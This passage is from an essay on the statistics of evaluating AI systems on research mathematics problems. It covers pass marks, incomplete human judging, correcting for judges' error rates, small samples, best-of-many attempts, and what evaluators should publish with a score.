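Allowing minor revisions triples ProofCouncil's total and raises the UCLA system's from one to five. Allowing major revisions adds only one problem to each. So the totals depend mostly on whether minor revisions count. First Proof had good reason to count them, but the first column is more relevant to someone who wants answers that need no expert editing, and there ProofCouncil has no lead over ChatGPT.

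Failing every answer with missing or incorrect references would change the totals even more. Abouzaid and colleagues list the answers in which referees found such errors. If those answers failed, ProofCouncil would keep two of its six passes and ChatGPT one of its five. ProofCouncil would lose its pass on problem 5, where all three referees rated its answer essentially flawless. The problem there was apparently that the answer didn't cite a source at the point where it used it. This rule seems too strict for a test of mathematical ability, but it would be reasonable for judging whether an answer is ready to publish.

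ProofCouncil's middle score also depends on how problem 6 is counted, which it never answered because of server errors. It solved 6 of 10 problems (60%), or 6 of the 9 it answered (67%). The 60% is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the system, since its users could also face failed runs. A comparison of mathematical ability could leave problem 6 out, but should then leave it out for every system, which lowers both ChatGPT and the UCLA system to 4 of 9. Comparing ProofCouncil's 6 of 9 with ChatGPT's 5 of 10 would understate ProofCouncil's lead, because problem 6 was one of the easier ones for these systems.

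Howlett gave ranges instead, such as "four to five" for ChatGPT, explaining that some answers were borderline and the threshold was unclear. A range is more informative than a single number, but the full list of grades is better still, because readers can apply their own pass mark.

### What counts as one problem

Machine-checked proofs remove most doubts about the pass mark, but someone must still decide what to count. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, with proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those. The problem website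 marks a fifth as solved, but whether it is solved depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind. Of the other two problems, the agent settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other. The same correct proofs could therefore give a count of nine, seven, five or four.

The total number of problems can also mislead, because some may be unsolvable. Epoch AI's earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has 50 problems that ask for an object a program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of them have no solution of the required kind. A model that solves 10 of the 50 scores 20%. If 10% of the problems are unsolvable, it solved 10 of the 45 solvable ones, or 22%. If 40% are unsolvable, it solved 10 of 30, or 33%. The highest possible score might therefore be only 60%, though this doesn't affect comparisons between models on the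 same problems.

### When people judge only some of the answers

In UQ, people had judged about half of the answers that passed the AI screen by September 2025. The last column shows how many of the screened answers could be right, assuming that the verdicts so far are correct:

| Model | Passed the screen | Judged | Right | Right among judged | Possible total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
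| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 4 to 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 3 to 18 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 | 14% | 2 to 13 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 | 4% | 1 to 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 to 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 3 |

It's safer to calculate these percentages from the counts, because Nie and colleagues misprint two of the screening rates. For a subset of 25 questions, they give 3 out of 25 as 4.0% instead of 12%, and 1 out of 25 as 2.0% instead of 4%.

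The model with the most right answers is o3-pro, followed by Gemini. Gemini ranks first and o3-pro fourth by the share of judged answers that were right. Both rankings are valid. A model that gets more answers through the screen has more chances to be right, while a higher share of right answers means that reviewers spend less of their time on wrong ones.

o3-pro's possible total ranges from 4 correct answers, if all 29 of its unjudged answers are wrong, to 33, if they are all right. That is 0.8% to 6.6% of the 500 questions, compared with 0.6% to 3.6% for Gemini. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which model solved more questions.

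Nie and colleagues warn that the judged answers lean towards wrong ones, because it's easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it's right. The share of right answers among them may therefore not hold for the unjudged answers. If it did, o3-pro would have 75 × 4/46, or about 6.5, right answers and Gemini would have 25 × 3/10, or 7.5, putting Gemini slightly ahead on total right answers too.

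Suppose, for example, that 12 of o3-pro's 75 screened answers are right. If reviewers reach a verdict on one third of the right answers and two thirds of the wrong ones, they will judge 4 right answers and 42 wrong ones. These match the published counts and give a rate of 8.7%, although the true rate in this example is 16%. Readers can't tell from the counts alone whether this happened or reviewers picked answers to judge at random.

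Evaluators could avoid this by choosing a random sample in advance and continuing until every answer in it has a verdict. Twenty randomly chosen answers, all with verdicts, would probably give a better measure of o3-pro's capability than 46 that reviewers happened to finish. If no reviewer can judge some of the answers, evaluators can report those few as undecided and give a range for the score.

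These ranges also leave out the answers that the screen rejected. In the exam test, the screen rejected about two right answers for every right answer it accepted. At that rate, o3-pro, with four confirmed answers, would have about 12 right answers among its 500, even if none of its unjudged answers is right.

### Correcting for judges' mistakes

Two numbers describe how often a judge errs. *Sensitivity*, another name for recall, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The observed success rate is a mixture of right answers that the judge accepted and wrong answers that slipped through:

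observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a judge has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity and accepts 10% of a model's answers, the estimated true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. So nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the judge accepted 5% of the answers, the estimate would be zero, because this judge would accept 5% even if all the answers were wrong.

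The correction matters much less for a strong model. Here is what the same 95% judge does with 1,000 answers:

| | 5% of answers right | 60% of answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 47.5 | 570 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 47.5 | 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 2.5 | 30 |
| Observed success rate | 9.5% | 59% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 50% | 97% |

When few answers are right, false positives nearly double the score. When 60% are right, the judge rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones, so the score is slightly too low. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when half the answers are right. False positives therefore matter most while models seldom succeed, and false negatives matter more as models improve. For a system like ProofCouncil, which solved nine of ten problems in October, referees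 who wrongly reject unfamiliar arguments may now be a bigger problem than referees who accept wrong ones.

Judges' mistakes can also make progress look smaller than it is. If a model's true success rate rises from 1% to 5%, the rate this judge reports rises from 5.9% to 9.5%, so a fivefold improvement looks like an increase of about 60%.

The catch is that somebody has to know the judge's error rates. For low scores, the estimate depends heavily on specificity, as this table shows for a sensitivity of 95%:

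| Specificity | Estimated true rate if the judge accepts 10% | If the judge accepts 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0% | 59% |
| 95% | 5.6% | 61% |
| 98% | 8.6% | 62% |
| 100% | 10.5% | 63% |

A judge would have to grade hundreds of wrong answers to distinguish a specificity of 95% from 98% with much confidence. Nobody has measured the specificity of UQ's reviewers. If their sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, the estimated number of right answers would fall from four to about two out of 46 for o3-pro, but would hardly change from three out of ten for Gemini. The reviewers did confirm at least one wrong answer, since DeepSeek-R1's only confirmed answer appears to be the statistics formula that fails for two or more columns.

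Error rates from one set of answers may not apply to another. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked GPT models to prove or refute 200 random conjectures from recent mathematics papers. The models proposed answers to 125, and 84% of those passed a review by a new instance of the same model. No experts checked the answers.

In the AdvancedMathBench tests, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of right proofs and rejected 73.3% of wrong ones. Reviewers with the same error rates would have accepted only about 79% of the answers in this study, even if every answer had been right. The actual reviewers accepted 84%, so using those error rates in the formula would put the share of right answers at an impossible 110%. The reviewers were probably more lenient than GPT-5.5 was in the AdvancedMathBench tests, perhaps because they were judging their own model's work or because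 the answers were easier to follow. Nobody can yet turn the 84% into an estimate of how many of the conjectures the models resolved.

Jenne and colleagues also found that some counterexamples worked only because the conjecture left out a condition. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with one point. An expert checking only the logic would accept these, and the formula can't correct for that because the verdict is right for the question as written.

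Rechecking a random sample of verdicts is usually better than borrowing error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 40 of 400 answers and rejects 360. A more careful panel rechecks 20 of the accepted answers and finds 10 right, then rechecks 60 of the rejected ones and finds one right. The estimated number of right answers is 40 × 10/20 + 360 × 1/60 = 26, or 6.5%. This method doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but it assumes the panel is right. The estimate is rough because the one right answer found among the rejected ones adds six to the total.

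### How little ten problems can show

Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely, even if every verdict is correct. For a score of 6 out of 10, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 26% to 88%. For ProofCouncil's 9 out of 10 in the third batch, it runs from 55% to nearly 100%. A score of 60 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 50–70%, but with three referees per problem, grading 100 problems would take 300 specialists.

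These intervals assume that the problems are a random sample from some larger collection. First Proof's were not, because the organisers dropped candidates that public models could solve easily and balanced the rest across fields. The interval still gives a sense of how much luck is involved, but it doesn't apply to research mathematics in general. Jenne and colleagues came closer to a random sample. They chose 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so a few papers with long lists of conjectures couldn't dominate the results.

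A single run also can't show how consistent a system is. One system might solve the same six problems every time and never solve the other four. Another might have a 60% chance on each of the ten. Both could score 6 on one run, but on the next, the first would score 6 again, while the second could easily score anything from 4 to 8.

When two systems attempt the same problems, comparing them problem by problem is more informative. On the nine second-batch problems that both answered, ProofCouncil passed two that ChatGPT failed (problems 3 and 5), and ChatGPT passed none that ProofCouncil failed. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so both disagreements would favour ProofCouncil a quarter of the time. The other seven problems, which both systems passed or both failed, give no evidence of which is better.

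Larger benchmarks may contain fewer independent problems than they seem to. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on it. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures (3%), and the other four systems settled none. The 95% interval is 0.4% to about 10% for two successes in 68 and 0 to 5% for none, so the difference could be luck.

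Those intervals also assume that success on one conjecture is independent of success on the others. Three of the 68 conjectures come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single proof could add 3 successes, or 4.4 percentage points. Another seven are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think it would be surprising, but possible, for one new insight to solve all seven.

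### Many attempts and only the best one shown

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A company that reports the best of 20 attempts is therefore measuring something different from an evaluator who allows one. Both measures can be useful. A researcher with a hard problem may be happy to run a model 20 times, but someone then has to find the right attempt among the wrong ones.

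The same calculation applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model can't solve a problem at all, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers. If the judge grades 20 attempts and its mistakes are independent, there's again a 64% chance that it accepts at least one. The published result would then be a false proof. The true figure could be much lower or higher, because the attempts may share an error that the judge catches every time or misses every time. Still, an answer picked from a large pool needs more checking than one from a single attempt.

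Leaving out failed problems has a similar effect. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and cite Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the community wiki on AI and Erdős problems also omits the number of problems attempted, and mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones.

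OpenAI's October release shows how much the denominator matters. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to its model, which gives several possible success rates:

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's account | 234 | 5.9% |
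| A complete Lean certificate | 156 | 3.9% |

Any of these rates is extraordinary, since Leech and colleagues describe all 4,000 problems as major open problems. But a reader who saw only the released papers might have imagined a much higher success rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% rate that OpenAI announced earlier. The two rates don't show that the model got worse unless the earlier problems were similar.

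The cost of a success should include the cost of the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each success took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost about as much, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on all 4,000 attempts, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per success.

Extra attempts can also take a form that is less obvious than repeated runs. Jenne and colleagues gave the conjectures that one GPT model left unresolved to a second, along with the first model's work, and then repeated the process with a third. The share of conjectures with a proposed answer rose from 41% after the first pass to 54% after the second and 62.5% after the third. Because the models differed and the last was the strongest, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the extra attempts.

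*Ansatz*, another system for mathematical research, also had a second chance, in its case extra time on two problems. Its developers tested it on First Proof's third-batch problems after the official results and reported nine solutions, the same number as ProofCouncil. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, two problems were unsolved when the initial time limit ran out. The developers lifted the limit for both, and Ansatz solved one. Under the initial limit, its score would presumably have been eight.

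Ansatz was also graded differently. A language model compared its conclusions with the published answers but didn't review its proofs. First Proof's referees rejected answers such as 6D, which relied on an unjustified claim to reach the required conclusion. Such answers might have passed if only their conclusions had been checked. Ansatz did, however, work without web access, which ProofCouncil had. The two scores of nine therefore don't show that the systems are equally good.

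Even when each system gets one attempt per problem, their budgets can be very different. ProofCouncil's second-batch run cost $3,186 and ChatGPT's cost $117, so the money spent on one ProofCouncil run would have paid for 27 ChatGPT runs. Nobody knows how many problems ChatGPT would have solved in 27 runs, or how many wrong answers the referees would have had to read to find out.

### Combining several judges

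When several judges grade each answer, the simplest method is a majority vote, but this treats a careful specialist and a lenient non-specialist as equals. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an alternative in 1979, for cases such as doctors who disagree about the same patients. It estimates how reliable each judge is even though nobody knows the right answers:

1. Start with a guess at which answers are right, such as the majority vote.
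2. Treat that guess as correct and estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to the more reliable judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 10% of the answers are right, and the method estimates that judge A has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while B and C have 70% for both. If A rejects an answer and B and C accept it, a majority vote passes it, even though the probability that it's right is only 6%. The odds start at 1 to 9. A's rejection multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, and each acceptance by B or C multiplies them by 0.70/0.30. If all three accept the answer, the probability is 92%.

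An evaluator can then add up these probabilities instead of counting passes. Four borderline answers at 50% each would add two to the score, whereas a vote might count all four or none.

The method needs at least three judges. Two judges' verdicts have four possible patterns (both accept, both reject, or either one accepts alone), and the shares of these patterns provide three independent numbers. But the method has to estimate five unknowns, which are two error rates for each judge and the share of right answers. Three judges provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if their errors are independent.

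Dawid and Skene's method also needs each judge to grade many answers. First Proof's second batch had 30 referees, so the method would have needed to estimate 60 error rates, two per referee, from at most 117 verdicts. Each referee graded no more than four answers, all to the same problem, so the estimates would have been nearly worthless. Reading the referees' reasons, as the editors did, makes much more sense there. The method is better suited to AI validators, since the same few models can grade hundreds of answers.

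The main danger is shared mistakes. If two validators from the same company miss the same kind of error, they will keep agreeing with each other. The method may then rate both as reliable and a third validator, which keeps catching the error, as unreliable. Adding more models from the same family would make this worse. A few answers with trusted expert verdicts can reveal the problem, so an evaluator should include some even if the method doesn't require them.

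### What to publish with a score

Adamczewski and Bloom's remedy for undisclosed failures is a fixed set of problems with a fixed budget. By default, each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. Evaluators who rely on expert verdicts can do the same, but they also need to describe the judging. A reader needs to know:

- **The problems:** how the evaluators chose them, whether they fixed the list in advance, and what happened on every one, including blanks and technical failures.
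- **The attempts:** how many the system made at each problem, who or what chose the answer to submit, and whether anyone extended a time limit.
- **The conditions:** the model version, the total cost including failures, web access, and any human help. In First Proof's third batch, for example, only three of the five systems had web search on.
- **The grades:** how many answers received each grade, and whether the evaluators set the pass mark before they saw the answers.
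- **The answers nobody judged:** how many answers a screen rejected, how many passed, how many people judged, and how they chose those.
- **The judges:** how many read each answer, what they knew about the system and the solution, and how often a recheck changed their verdict.
- **Results for each problem:** these let readers compare two systems directly and update the score if someone later overturns a verdict.

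First Proof publishes most of this, including the answers, referee reports, costs and logs. It mainly lacks repeated runs and a second grading by different referees, both of which would be expensive. UQ's counts are enough to calculate a range for each model, but not to work out how much the choice of which answers to judge affected the results. OpenAI's October release included the prompts for only ten of its proofs, according to Leech and colleagues.

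A short statement can cover a lot of this. For ProofCouncil's second-batch run, it could read: "Answers to 6 of the 10 problems passed, 2 essentially flawless and 4 needing minor revisions. Server errors left one problem unanswered. ProofCouncil had one attempt per problem, no human help and a 24-hour limit, and the run cost $3,186. Two or three specialists read each answer, and nobody has measured how often they err."
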